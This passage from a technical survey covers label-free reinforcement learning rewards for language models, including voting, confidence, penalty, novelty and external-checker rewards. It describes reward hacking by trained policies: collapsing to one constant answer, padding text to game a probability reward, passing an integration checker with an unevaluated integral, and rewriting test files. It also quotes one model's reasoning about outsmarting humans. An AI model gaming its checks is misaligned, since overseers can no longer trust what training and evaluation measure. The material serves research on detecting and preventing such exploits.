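The example works only because the wrong answer was more fragile than the right one. Du and colleagues prove that their rule selects the true answer, but the proof assumes that unlearning suppresses the popular wrong answer and largely preserves the true one, which is most of what they set out to prove. They acknowledge that the method corrects little when both sets agree on a wrong answer.

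This is the case in a collapse, where a policy that is almost certain to box 1 will probably still box 1 after one small step. The method may have no effect at all on the most certain tokens, because the trainer caps $p$ just below 1 before computing the loss. With an ordinary cap, tokens above it contribute no gradient.

Du and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and one Llama model on DAPO-14k for two passes, or about 220 steps. They report average accuracy on eight test sets.

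| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3% | 40.0% | 44.9% |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 27.8% | 46.4% | 50.2% |
| Co-rewarding-I | 30.6% | 46.7% | 50.2% |
| Co-rewarding-II | 29.3% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| Dual Consensus | 31.4% | 47.4% | 50.9% |
| True labels | 31.5% | 47.8% | 53.5% |

The gains over plain voting are about a point or less on the Qwen models, and the harmonic mean seems to contribute little to them. When Du and colleagues replaced it with the ordinary vote on Qwen3-8B-Base, the average over five test sets fell from 56.3% to 56.0%. The rule for when to train on the altered copy's rollouts mattered much more. The full method includes them only while recent agreement is above one half, and including them all the time lowered the average to 53.4%. The size of the unlearning step also matters. A step about three times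 the best size reduced the average to 50.5%.

The method helped more in test-time training, where Llama averaged 34.5% on four test sets, compared with 31.2% with TTRL. A wrong vote usually becomes permanent in that setting, so correcting it in the first few steps helps more.

### Agreement along the reasoning path

In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) use a reward, CoVo, based on how a solution arrives at its answer. It combines consistency and volatility. The trainer samples several solutions to a question and splits each into steps. After every step, it measures the probability the policy assigns to each final answer that the sampled solutions reached.

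Suppose a solution ends in 7, and the policy's top answer at five successive points is 12, 7, 12, 7 and 7. The top answer is 7 at three of the five points, so the solution's consistency is 0.6. If the points are numbered from 0, the last one with a different top answer is point 2, so the volatility is 2/5, or 0.4. On MATH and on MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, Zhang and colleagues found that the top answer tends to settle on the solution's final answer early in correct solutions and to keep changing for longer in incorrect ones.

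To turn this into a reward, the method groups solutions by final answer and represents each solution as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility. Every solution in a group receives a reward equal to the length of the group's average arrow, plus a bonus for less predictable text. Volatility affects the reward only when it varies within a group. If all the arrows point the same way, their angle doesn't change the length of the average, so a group of equally volatile solutions is not penalized.

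Zhang and colleagues designed CoVo partly because a policy can earn reward from a majority vote by answering 0 to every problem. Their formula doesn't clearly rule this out. A policy with a strong general preference for 0 would assign 0 the highest probability at every step of every solution. Solutions ending in 0 would then count as perfectly consistent, while a correct solution ending in 7 would count as inconsistent until its last steps. CoVo may make the exploit harder to find at the start, but it seems to reward a policy that has already moved towards it.

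The experiments used instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen2.5 models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 51.2% on MATH-500, close to the 51.8% it reached with true labels, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 68.2%, up from 65.4% with worked examples in the prompt. These are final accuracies, so they provide little evidence about how long training would stay stable.

### Several models

Adding other models does not necessarily stop a policy from controlling its own reward. When Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four judges, the reward became smoother, but the late collapse remained. Four judges that share a tendency to agree are probably not much harder for the policy to exploit than one.

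RLCCF (reinforcement learning from coevolutionary collective feedback, 2025) has several models answer each question. Their pooled answers decide the pseudo-label, and all the models train on it. This removes the problem of persuasion, because no model reads another's solution. Models with different training should also share fewer mistakes than two answers from the same model would.

The models soon become less independent, though, because they all learn from the same vote. RLCCF also gives more weight to models whose own answers agree with each other. That is sensible at first, when agreement goes with accuracy, but a model that has collapsed to one answer would get the most weight because its answers always agree. Keeping one of the models frozen, or weighting each by its accuracy on a few labelled questions, would probably be safer. Comparing the group with a single policy that samples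 the same total number of rollouts would show how much the diversity contributes.

### How well the stability claims hold up

The table applies the test from the start of this section. "Baseline" means the same training without the remedy.

| Remedy | Did the baseline collapse? | Training questions | Model families | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow teacher (Co-rewarding-II) | Yes | MATH, DAPO-14k | Qwen, Llama | Prevented collapse for up to 330 steps |
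| Slow copy with a quarter of the votes (M-GRPO) | Accuracy fell sharply, possibly for another reason | MATH | Qwen | Prevented the decline; number of steps not stated |
| Frozen labels | Fresh votes were less stable | Mathematics | Qwen | Stable; number of steps not stated |
| Reworded questions (Co-rewarding-I) | Yes | MATH, DAPO-14k | Qwen, Llama | Stable on MATH, collapsed on DAPO-14k |
| More rollouts | Yes | MATH | Qwen | Delayed collapse |
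| Average of four judges | Yes | GSM8K | Qwen | Did not prevent collapse |
| Dual Consensus | None reported | DAPO-14k | Qwen, Llama | Not tested past a collapse |

The accuracies reported for CoVo don't place it in any of these groups, and the design of RLCCF alone doesn't either.

Only the slow teacher meets all the conditions, and its result comes from a fairly short run. At 128 questions per step, 330 steps is about 42,000 questions, counting repeats. Plain majority voting in He et al., with its most stable settings, lasted for about 64,000 questions before it collapsed. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the models and learning rates differed, but they show how much careful tuning can achieve without changing the votes.

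Results from Du and colleagues support the same conclusion. They ran plain voting at a third of the learning rate used in *Co-rewarding*, and on Qwen3-8B-Base it did as well as both Co-rewarding methods. Much of the slow teacher's advantage may therefore depend on settings that make plain voting fail early. A trainer should first lower the learning rate and see whether plain voting still collapses within the planned run.

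If it does, frozen labels are the remedy that takes the least compute to try, because they need no second model and no extra rollouts once training has begun. When accuracy on a labelled held-out set has clearly risen, the trainer could take a new vote from the best checkpoint and freeze the resulting labels. None of these studies tested such a schedule, but it would let the labels improve while an outside check limits when the policy can change them.

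## Combining reward terms and penalties

Slow teachers and reworded questions change which answers decide the vote. A trainer can also leave the vote unchanged and add a second reward term, a penalty, or a rule that cancels the reward for a known exploit. The addition must make the exploit earn less reward than honest answering, and a short calculation shows when it can.

### When a second term is enough

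Suppose the reward is $w$ times the majority-vote reward plus $1-w$ times a second score between 0 and 1. A policy that tries to solve every question matches the vote in a share $m$ of its rollouts and averages $s_1$ on the second score. A policy that gives one answer to everything always matches the vote and averages $s_0$. The first earns $wm+(1-w)s_1$ and the second earns $w+(1-w)s_0$, so honest answering earns more only if

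$$(1-w)(s_1-s_0)>w(1-m)$$

The table gives the gap $s_1-s_0$ that the second score has to exceed.

| Weight on the vote | Honest agreement 0.6 | Honest agreement 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 (impossible) | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

The condition is hardest to meet on difficult questions, where honest rollouts disagree most. When honest agreement is 0.6, even a perfect second score, which gives honest answers 1 and the exploit 0, is not enough to meet it once the vote's weight reaches about 0.71.

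Multiplying the two scores removes the need to choose a weight. If the scores are uncorrelated across honest rollouts, honest answering earns $m s_1$ and the exploit earns $s_0$, so the exploit earns less whenever $s_0 < m s_1$. The drawback is that a response that scores zero on either part earns nothing, however well it does on the other.

A trainer can estimate the gap before training by scoring a few hundred ordinary rollouts, replacing the final answer in each with 1, and scoring them again. If the two averages are close, no choice of weight will help. Even a large initial gap may shrink, because training favours versions of the exploit that also do well on the second score, and $s_0$ rises as the policy finds them.

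When the votes are unanimous, even a very small extra term drives the GRPO update at full strength, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose the vote has a weight of 0.99, all eight rollouts answer 12, and the second score, with a weight of 0.01, is 0.50 for four of them and 0.51 for the other four. The rewards are 0.9950 and 0.9951, but the advantages are −1 and +1 because the division cancels the weight of 0.01. This helps if the extra term favours correct answers, but a term that favours slightly longer text will make the text longer without limit.

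Algorithms that only subtract the mean, such as RLOO, don't have this problem. Another way to avoid it is to compute the advantages for each reward separately and add them with fixed weights. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) uses an objective of this form, a weighted sum of losses, one per reward.

### Length and format terms

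Format rewards fail the inequality at any weight. A response that ends in a boxed 1 satisfies the format as well as a correct solution does, so $s_1-s_0$ is zero. The term is still useful early in training, when the policy is learning to box its answers, but it cannot lower the reward for a constant answer relative to a correct solution.

Length terms have the same weakness. A minimum length would have penalised Shafayat and colleagues' policy, which wrote only a few incoherent tokens before boxing 1 as its answer. But Rahman and colleagues' policy wrote full, sound solutions and then boxed 0, so no length rule would have affected it.

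A rule that targets only the visible symptom can leave the flaw in the reward intact, as the sequence-probability reward illustrates. In the earlier example, a bare guess of 5 tokens had a probability of 0.168 and a worked solution of 200 tokens had 0.000035. Suppose the trainer now requires at least 200 tokens. The policy can write the same guess and add 195 predictable tokens, each with a probability of 0.999. The padded guess has a probability of about 0.138, nearly 4,000 times that of the solution. The reward still favours guessing, and the problem is harder to diagnose because response length now looks normal.

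### Rules against specific exploits

A trainer who sees a policy give 1 as its final answer to every question might set the reward for that answer to zero. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the policy can still win every vote by repeating any of the other 999. The change also penalises correct solutions to questions whose answer is 1.

Penalizing a correct solution by mistake is especially harmful under GRPO. Suppose all eight rollouts for a question are correct, but a rule against padding cancels the reward of one because its solution is unusually long. That rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. The group would have had no effect on the policy without the rule, but now the update pushes strongly against a correct solution, possibly the most careful one. This can happen even in a run that would never have developed the exploit.

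Rules that cancel rewards can also remove the training signal. Shen and colleagues' judge reward sets scores below a threshold to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, eight attempts at a hard question that score between 0.1 and 0.4 would all earn 0, and under GRPO the question would have no effect. The threshold is useful if the scores below it are mostly noise, but a weak policy may score below it on nearly every question. Logging the share of groups with identical rewards before and after adding a rule shows how much training signal the rule removes.

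### The KL penalty and the training settings

The tuning runs by He and colleagues show how far the KL penalty and three other settings can delay collapse under the majority-vote reward. The table compares each change with their default of no KL penalty, a sampling temperature of 1.0, 8 rollouts per question, and one update per batch of 64 questions.

| Setting | Onset of collapse | Effect on the peak |
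|---|---|---|
| KL penalty of 0.005 | About 40 steps later than without it | Small early gain, with more variation during training |
| Temperature of 0.6 or 0.8 | Label accuracy soon became unstable | Worse than at 1.0 |
| Temperature of 1.2 | Later than at 1.0 | Lower than at 1.0 |
| Mini-batch of 1 question | Within 20 steps | Not stated |
| Mini-batch of 16 or 32 questions | Later than with 1, earlier than with 64 | Not stated |
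| 4 rollouts | None in one pass through the data | Competitive with 8 on some measures |
| 16 rollouts | Within 220 steps | Not stated |
| 32 rollouts | Within 180 steps | Not stated |

One proposed explanation for the KL penalty's small effect is that the vote and the reference model pull the policy in opposite directions, and training swings between the two. A simpler explanation is that the penalty was too weak. With a fixed reward, keeping an answer's probability from rising above 80% when it starts at 40% would take a coefficient of about 0.56, more than 100 times the one used.

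A penalty that strong would probably stop the policy from giving the same answer to every question, but it would also stop the policy from becoming certain of correct answers. The experiment compared only one positive coefficient with zero, so it doesn't show whether a value in between would be a better compromise.

Mini-batch size has the largest effect in the table. With a mini-batch of one question, the trainer makes 64 updates from each batch of rollouts, and all but the first use rollouts from an older version of the policy. He et al. attribute the collapse to these outdated rewards. But 20 steps at 64 updates each is 1,280 updates, and their longest run with one update per step collapsed at around 1,000. The number of updates may therefore explain much of the difference. Repeating the small-batch run with a lower learning rate would help separate the two causes.

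With more rollouts, the vote is more likely to pick the policy's most likely answer, even when that answer is wrong. In the earlier example of a policy that gives one of two answers 60% of the time, the other answer wins about 29% of votes with 8 rollouts and about 13% with 32. Larger groups also keep reinforcing the majority answer for longer, because unanimous groups have no effect and larger groups are less often unanimous. Once the majority answer has 95% of the probability, about a fifth of groups of 32 are unanimous, compared with two thirds of groups of 8.

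This would explain why collapse came sooner with more rollouts, but larger groups had the opposite effect in Bai and colleagues' runs and in Ding's simulations. The effect probably depends on how often the policy's preferred answers are right, so the number of rollouts is worth testing for each model and dataset.

For the confidence rewards, He and colleagues found much the same pattern, with some exceptions. A temperature of 1.2 delayed collapse considerably under both entropy rewards and sequence probability. Under self-certainty, it kept the policy from settling and gave lower accuracy than a temperature of 1.0. Mini-batch size had little effect under self-certainty. The KL penalty slightly improved label accuracy under the entropy rewards but didn't prevent collapse.

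### A bonus for varied answers across a batch

The usual entropy bonus rewards uncertainty about each question, which works directly against the vote. Ding tested a bonus that rewards only variety across questions. In his two-answer model, let $\bar p$ be the average probability of yes over all questions in the batch. The trainer adds

$$\gamma\,H(\bar p),\qquad H(\bar p)=-\bar p\ln\bar p-(1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)$$

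to the objective, where $\gamma$ is the weight. If the policy is certain of yes on 8 of 16 questions and certain of no on the other 8, $\bar p$ is 0.5 and the entropy reaches its maximum of 0.69. If it is certain of yes on all 16, the entropy is 0. The policy can therefore become sure of every answer without losing the bonus, as long as the answers differ.

The bonus counteracts the shared preference that, in Ding's theory, makes all answers drift together. The weight needed to stop the drift depends on the policy's confidence but never exceeds 0.5. It is about 0.44 when the policy starts with a 62% preference for one answer.

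The simulations matched the calculation. With a weight of 0.5 or more, no run collapsed on up to 8,192 questions, and accuracy ended at 78%, close to the initial 80%. A weight of 0.25 prevented collapse on 512 questions but not on 8,192.

The small Transformer behaved differently. Without the bonus, 7 of 8 runs ended up giving almost every input the same answer. This happened in 2 of 8 runs with a weight of 0.25, and in none of the 24 runs with weights of 0.5, 1 and 2. But accuracy fell from 82% to about chance at every weight. When the bonus prevented the constant answer, the network learned the arbitrary balanced rule described earlier, which matched no simple feature of the input more than 58% of the time.

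The simulated model has only one parameter that all questions share, whereas a network has many. Before the run, Ding measured how strongly training moves the answers along each shared direction. The strength was 14,500 for the general preference for yes or no and 5,100, 2,500 and 2,300 for the next three directions, compared with 94 for the average effect of a question on its own answer. Once the bonus blocks the strongest direction, training moves the answers mainly along the next one. Ding concludes that a full remedy would have to suppress every shared direction that doesn't match the policy's existing answers, which nobody has yet tried.

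The bonus scores honest answers above a constant answer, but gives them the same score as an arbitrary balanced rule. A language model could easily find such a rule, for example answering each mathematics problem with the last number in its text. The model's rollouts would agree on every question and its answers would vary across the batch, so it would earn both the vote reward and the bonus. Nobody has tested the bonus on a pretrained language model, so this exploit remains hypothetical.

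The bonus also assumes that the correct answers are varied. If 90% of the claims in a dataset are true, a policy that labels every claim correctly would lose part of the bonus, and a high weight on the bonus would push the policy towards calling some true claims false.

### Rewards for novelty

Another way to keep variety is to reward rollouts for differing from others on the same question. EVOL-RL (2025) combines a novelty reward with the majority vote. The effect of a novelty reward depends on what has to be new.

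Novel reasoning can preserve several routes to an answer, which should slow the loss of variety. It does little to prevent a constant answer, because the policy can vary the text while giving the same answer. Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed policy wrote nearly random words before its boxed 1, and those words would probably count as highly novel. If so, $s_0$ is higher than $s_1$, and the second term strengthens the incentive it was meant to offset.

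Rewarding novel final answers directly conflicts with rewarding agreement with the majority vote. In the eight rollouts that end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 7, 7, 3 and 9, the correct answer is 7. If the novelty score is the share of rollouts with a different answer and the two terms have equal weight, each 12 earns 0.75, the 3 and the 9 earn about 0.44, and each 7 earns about 0.38. With weights of 0.2 on the vote and 0.8 on novelty, the 3 and the 9 earn 0.70, while each 12 and each 7 earns 0.60. Changing the weights shifts the highest reward between the most common answer and the rarest ones, but never to the correct answer.

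### Seven reward terms in DecomposeRL

Combining several reward terms might prevent exploits that a single extra term leaves open. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to check claims against a document, using the sum of seven equally weighted terms as the reward. The policy breaks each claim into questions, answers them from the document, and ends with a verdict of "supported" or "refuted". A separate, fixed judge, Qwen3-32B, provides several of the terms.

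Some terms depend on the correct verdict, so the method changes them for claims without a label. The last two columns show the change in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on supported and refuted claims), in percentage points, when the team removed one term from a fully labelled run. "Familiar" refers to nine test sets from sources similar to the training data, and "new" refers to two other test sets.

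| Term | What it rewards | On unlabelled claims | Familiar | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Following the required structure | Unchanged | Training fails | Training fails |
| Verdict | Matching the label | Dropped | Training fails | Training fails |
| Question count | Asking about as many questions as a reference model did | Unchanged | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Diversity | Questions that differ from one another | Unchanged | −0.6 | −3.2 |
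| Coverage | Answers from which the judge can reach the correct verdict | Agreement with the majority verdict of the 8 rollouts | −0.1 | −3.9 |
| Necessity | Questions without which the judge would get the verdict wrong | Questions whose removal changes the verdict | −0.1 | −4.8 |
| Joint quality | Answerable, single-point questions with faithful answers | Unchanged | −0.7 | −2.0 |

The joint-quality term multiplies its three parts for each question. If a question is clear and answerable but its answer contradicts the document, the product is zero, whereas an average would still give it two thirds of the reward. The seven terms are added, so a response can make up for a poor score on one with good scores on the others.

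Without a label, the necessity term can reward the misleading questions it was designed to prevent. A question that turns the judge's verdict from right to wrong scores −1, the lowest possible value, when a label is available. Without a label, the score depends only on whether removing the question changes the verdict, so the same question scores 1.

The terms that stay unchanged on unlabelled claims don't measure whether the verdict is correct either. A policy could ask only about the parts of each claim that the document supports, and call every claim supported. Its questions could be clear, varied and correctly answered, and its rollouts would agree with each other. Only the labelled claims would reliably penalise this.

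With labels for 10% of the claims, accuracy was 84.6% on the familiar test sets and 69.7% on the new ones, compared with 86.3% and 69.8% with all the labels. Roy Dipta and colleagues conclude that the combined reward provides most of the learning signal. But the starting model already reached 83.7% and 68.5% with a suitable prompt, which weakens that conclusion. On the familiar sets, training improved on that baseline by 0.9 points with 10% of the labels and 2.6 points with all of them.

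The ablation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the large differences come mainly from CoverBench, one of the two new test sets. The policy scored 60.6% there with 10% of the labels, 54.3% with half of them and 62.5% with all. The team attributes the dip to conflicting signals on claims with long evidence, but each score comes from a single run, so ordinary variation could explain much of it. Removing the necessity term lowered the CoverBench score by 8.6 points, but changing the share of labels moved it by almost as much, so the drop is hard to interpret.

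The ablation also does not show which terms prevent reward hacking, because every run in it had all the labels. The team reports no run without labels. Such a run would lack the verdict term, one of the two terms that training needed.

### Two outside judges together

Shen and colleagues come closer to testing whether imperfect rewards can compensate for each other's flaws. They trained small models to solve school mathematics problems by writing short programs. One reward was based on how strongly a judge, Qwen3-8B, preferred "Yes" to "No" when asked about a solution. The other came from a reranker, a separate model trained to estimate whether a solution is correct.

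Galactica-125M scored 33.1% on GSM8K after training on unlabelled problems with the judge alone, 33.0% with the reranker alone, and 40.7% with both. Adding a labelled term to both gave 40.1%, so the labels didn't improve accuracy further. The two rewards probably make different mistakes, so a faulty program that one scores highly often gets a lower reward from the other. The result isn't fully label-free, because the model was first trained on worked solutions and the reranker was trained on solutions to GSM8K problems.

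These are accuracies, and they say little about stability. Shen and colleagues report that runs without labels could collapse after their peak, while those with a labelled term stayed steady. The difference was clearer in their experiments on SVAMP, another set of school problems:

| Reward | Galactica-125M | CodeGen-350M |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 40.1% | 41.4% |
| Judge alone | 44.5% | Collapsed |
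| Reranker alone | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Labels and judge | 47.0% | 41.8% |
| Labels and reranker | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Labels, judge and reranker | 44.3% | 46.6% |

Before training, they had tested each reward on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution from SVAMP. The judge preferred the correct one in 93% of pairs and the reranker in 80.5%. The CodeGen run failed despite the judge's 93% accuracy because the test used solutions from the untrained model, and training moves the policy towards solutions that the judge gets wrong.

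The table lacks the most useful comparison for training without labels, a run on SVAMP that combines the judge and the reranker. That run would show whether two rewards that each led to collapse can prevent it when combined, or whether the policy eventually finds incorrect solutions that get high scores from both.

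## Rewards checked outside the model

The judge and the reranker in Shen et al.'s experiments were both trained models, and a policy can learn to write solutions that a model misjudges. A trainer can instead take the reward from something the policy doesn't influence, such as the result of running a program or the next word of an existing text. He et al. call these external rewards and consider them the more promising way to scale training without labels.

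Their first reason is that a compiler or proof checker applies the same rules however capable the policy becomes, whereas votes and confidence scores change with every update. Their second is that computation and unlabelled text are plentiful, so they can supply new information after sharpening has used up the information in the policy's own preferences.

When eight rollouts end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 7, 7, 3 and 9, a program that can recognise the correct answer, 7, rewards only the two that give it, although 12 is the most common answer. The policy therefore gains nothing by repeating 12 more often.

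But a checker that never changes can still become less reliable during training. Suppose it accepts every correct solution and one wrong solution in a thousand. While the policy is right 10% of the time, about 99% of the accepted solutions are correct. If the policy then learns to produce only the kind of wrong solution that passes, every accepted solution will be wrong. The scaling argument therefore needs a *sound* checker, one that never accepts a wrong solution. Even a sound checker may be *incomplete*, meaning that it rejects some correct solutions, and training then steers the policy away from them.

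### Running code

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model both to write programming tasks and to solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output. The policy has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Training works as follows:

1. The policy reads a few earlier tasks and proposes a new program and input.
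2. Python runs the program twice. It rejects programs that crash, use banned packages or give two different outputs. Otherwise, the output completes the task.
3. The policy attempts the task, and Python checks the answers. If the task is to find an input, any input that gives the right output counts.
4. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1.
5. The proposal earns a separate reward, which depends on the share $s$ of attempts that succeed. It is 0 if $s$ is 0 or 1, and $1-s$ otherwise. An invalid proposal earns −1.

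The process started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy rose from 27.5% to 38.4% on mathematics tests and from 52.0% to 55.2% on coding tests. The code-specialised version gained more, and its overall average of 50.4% was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points overall. Since Qwen2.5 models can improve in mathematics even with random rewards, a random-reward run on the same tasks would help show how much of the gain came from the checks.

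A policy that writes its own tasks might choose easy ones, which is why a task that every attempt solves earns the proposer nothing. If each of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the proposer's expected reward is

$$1-p-(1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, the proposer's expected reward is highest, at about 0.65, when the policy solves the task 26% of the time. The reward therefore favours hard tasks, but a task that the policy can only guess can earn as much as one that it can learn from. For example, a program might perform a thousand steps of arithmetic and return the remainder after division by 4. If the policy can't follow the steps, it guesses right a quarter of the time, and the proposer earns almost the maximum. Python would check every answer correctly, but the policy would learn nothing useful.

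The penalty for invalid proposals, however, may make trivial tasks the better choice for a model that is weak at programming. If an ambitious program would earn 0.5 when valid, it has to be valid more than two thirds of the time to earn more on average than a trivial program, which earns 0 without risking the penalty.

Both problems are deduced from the formula, and an ablation suggests that neither did much damage in practice. When Zhao and colleagues trained the policy to solve tasks but only prompted it to propose them, overall accuracy fell from 46.8% to 45.4%. Rewarding the proposals seems to have helped slightly, although this is one comparison on one model.

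The policy also must not be able to change the checker. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies this risk with a puzzle that a policy can pass by rewriting the test file instead of finding a solution. Execution also checks only the answer, not the reasoning before it. In one response from the Llama model, the reasoning included the aim "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

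### Checking a proposed solution

For some problems, a program can test a solution without being able to find one. *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) uses such a program for indefinite integrals. The checker picks five random points between −10 and 10 and takes a short interval around each. On each interval, it compares the value implied by the proposed solution with a numerical integral of the original function. It accepts the solution if the two differ by at most 1% on every interval.

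Models exploited a flaw in early versions of the checker by answering with the integration symbol itself. Such answers probably passed because an unevaluated integral is numerically equal to itself. Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to reject them. This is a clear case of reward hacking with an external reward, but it also shows an advantage of external rewards over voting, since a filter that fixes such a flaw keeps working as the policy changes.

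The remaining checker can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. It would accept $1000x$ as the integral of $1000+\sin x$, because the missing term changes the value on each interval by no more than about 0.1%. A correct answer that takes too long to evaluate fails after three retries. Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that the checker may make mistakes, and they graded their final results on the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, against the official solutions.

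A reliable check is also not enough if the policy almost never passes it. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained on ten integrals that it could not normally solve, its test accuracy never exceeded 3% and fell to 0% within 30 steps. Nearly every rollout was wrong, so the check gave almost all of them the same reward, and a separate reward for correct formatting may have driven most of the updates. This was an ordinary training failure, with no sign that the policy had exploited the checker.

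Simonds and Yoshiyama had a model write about 500 variants of each integral, most of them easier, and trained on those instead. Accuracy on 100 test integrals rose from 1% to 82%. The model wrote the variants before training and earned no reward for them, so training did not push it toward writing easy ones. Still, about 8% of the variants were effectively unsolvable, and in a later experiment the third round of simplification produced trivial problems, so they stopped after two.

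In that experiment, a 7B Qwen model's score on the 2025 Integration Bee qualifying exam rose from 50% to 73%. Further training on variants of each unsolved question raised it to 90%, but this figure isn't comparable with the others because it counts a question as solved if any answer passed the check during up to 100 steps of training. Simonds and Yoshiyama call this stage TTRL, but it is unrelated to Zuo and colleagues' method of the same name.

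Formal proof checkers come closest to the ideal in He and colleagues' argument. Lean, the best-known example, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic, so confident wording earns no reward. He and colleagues' main example of training on this kind of reward is AlphaProof, which used millions of mathematical problems that a program had translated into formal statements.

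The weak point is the translation into Lean, which can change the problem. Suppose a problem about a negative number $x$ becomes a formal statement in which $x$ is a natural number below zero. No such number exists, so any conclusion about it can be proved. Lean correctly accepts the proof, but the policy has not solved the original problem. An occasional mistake of this kind wastes some training, but a policy that writes its own formal statements could learn to make such mistakes because they are rewarded. The trainer should therefore reject statements whose assumptions contradict each other.

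### Predicting held-back text

Programs can check only a narrow range of tasks, but almost any text can provide a prediction exercise. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model read the beginning of a text, reason about what comes next and predict it. The reward was 1 if the prediction exactly matched the text of one or more whole tokens at the start of the real continuation, and 0 otherwise. Before training, they used a smaller model to remove positions where the next token was easy to guess.

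A policy that always predicts "the" is rewarded only when "the" comes next, however often its rollouts agree. Dong and colleagues argue that comparing predictions directly with the text minimises the risk of reward hacking, and this is true for the simplest exploits. But the reward measures whether the policy can predict what someone wrote, and what they wrote may be false. If a misconception is common in the corpus, the policy gets more reward for repeating it than for correcting it.

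They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B for 1,000 steps. The gains look very different depending on the baseline:

| Difficulty of the position | Before training, with reasoning | Before training, direct prediction | After training, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.3% | 41.6% | 45.1% |
| Medium | 1.7% | 29.5% | 33.6% |
| Hard | 1.4% | 20.4% | 23.8% |

Most of the rise in reward must come from learning to do the unfamiliar task at all, since the model could already predict far better without reasoning. The gain over predicting without reasoning is three to four points. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. Prediction accuracy on held-out text kept improving in measurements up to step 1,200, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether performance on other tasks stayed stable for as long.

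The corpus also weakens the claim that such training needs no labels. It consisted of 4,428 competition problems with worked solutions, so the text the model had to predict included expert reasoning and final answers. Results on ordinary web pages would better support He and colleagues' point that the supply of text is almost unlimited.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, did train on more general text, including web pages and academic papers. Their reward measures how much a piece of reasoning $c$ helps the policy predict the next token $x_t$:

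$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x_t\,|\,x_{<t},c)-\log \bar p(x_t\,|\,x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the preceding text, $p_\theta$ is the policy's probability, and $\bar p$ is the probability from a slowly updated copy of the policy that predicts without reasoning. The reward depends on the policy's own probability for a token that somebody else wrote. The policy can't raise the reward just by becoming more certain, because certainty about the wrong token lowers it.

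Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that the copy lags behind the policy partly to mitigate reward hacking. Under their published formulas, the lag can't have this effect, so any protection must come from the text itself. They compare several pieces of reasoning for the same token and subtract the group's average reward. The copy's term, $\log\bar p$, is the same for the whole group, so it cancels. If two pieces of reasoning give log-probabilities of −1 and −2, their advantages are +1 and −1 whatever the copy predicts.

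The method raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, science and general-knowledge tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary pre-training on the same tokens raised it to only 30.9%. After both models received the same further training with labels, the lead was 2.6 points. These are final scores, so they are weak evidence of how the reward would behave in a much longer run.

### A model that checks its own arithmetic

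He and colleagues tested their argument on Countdown, a puzzle in which the policy combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 24 from 3, 5, 7 and 8 with $3\times7+8-5$. A solution takes some search to find but only a little arithmetic to check. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and used another 1,000 for validation.

In He and colleagues' main runs, the model received its own expression with a list of checks and replied true or false, and that reply was the reward. A program checked the expressions only to measure accuracy and for a comparison run. They present this as a case study of external rewards because checking is easier than solving, but the reward is still the model's own judgement. Their point that a compiler doesn't weaken as the policy improves doesn't apply to this reward, because a language model can make arithmetic mistakes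 and a policy can learn which ones it makes.

Both models reached higher validation accuracy than they did with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. After the dip near step 200 described earlier, reward accuracy recovered to above 0.5 while true accuracy kept rising.

A reward accuracy just above 0.5 is weaker than the word "recovered" suggests. If half the policy's expressions are correct, a judge that always replies "true" also scores 0.5. The policy would learn nothing from such a judge, so its continued improvement shows that the real judge could distinguish some correct expressions from wrong ones. Even an inaccurate judge can do this. With the same even split, a judge that accepts 95% of correct expressions and 80% of wrong ones has a reward accuracy of only 57.5%, but it still rewards correct expressions more often. It also accepts many wrong expressions, which the policy can exploit.

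The result depended heavily on the prompt. Both prompts required the model to check that the expression was valid, used each number exactly once and equaled the target. Only the second prompt worked for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. It also barred the model from looking for its own solution and required it to immediately reject any expression that was empty or contained words.

An earlier experiment had shown the same sensitivity. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (also titled *RLSR*), Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown with a frozen copy of the model as the judge. The policy learned to exploit three of the four prompts they tried, and the judge then accepted many more wrong expressions. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, accuracy improved by about 20%, similar to the improvement when a program checked the answers. He and colleagues adapted their first prompt,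 which failed with the 1.7B base model, from this work.

### Why Countdown held and GSM8K collapsed

Rentschler and Roberts also had a model judge its own answers, and their run on GSM8K eventually collapsed. Both studies used Qwen3-4B-Base, so the difference can't be due to the choice of model.

| | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
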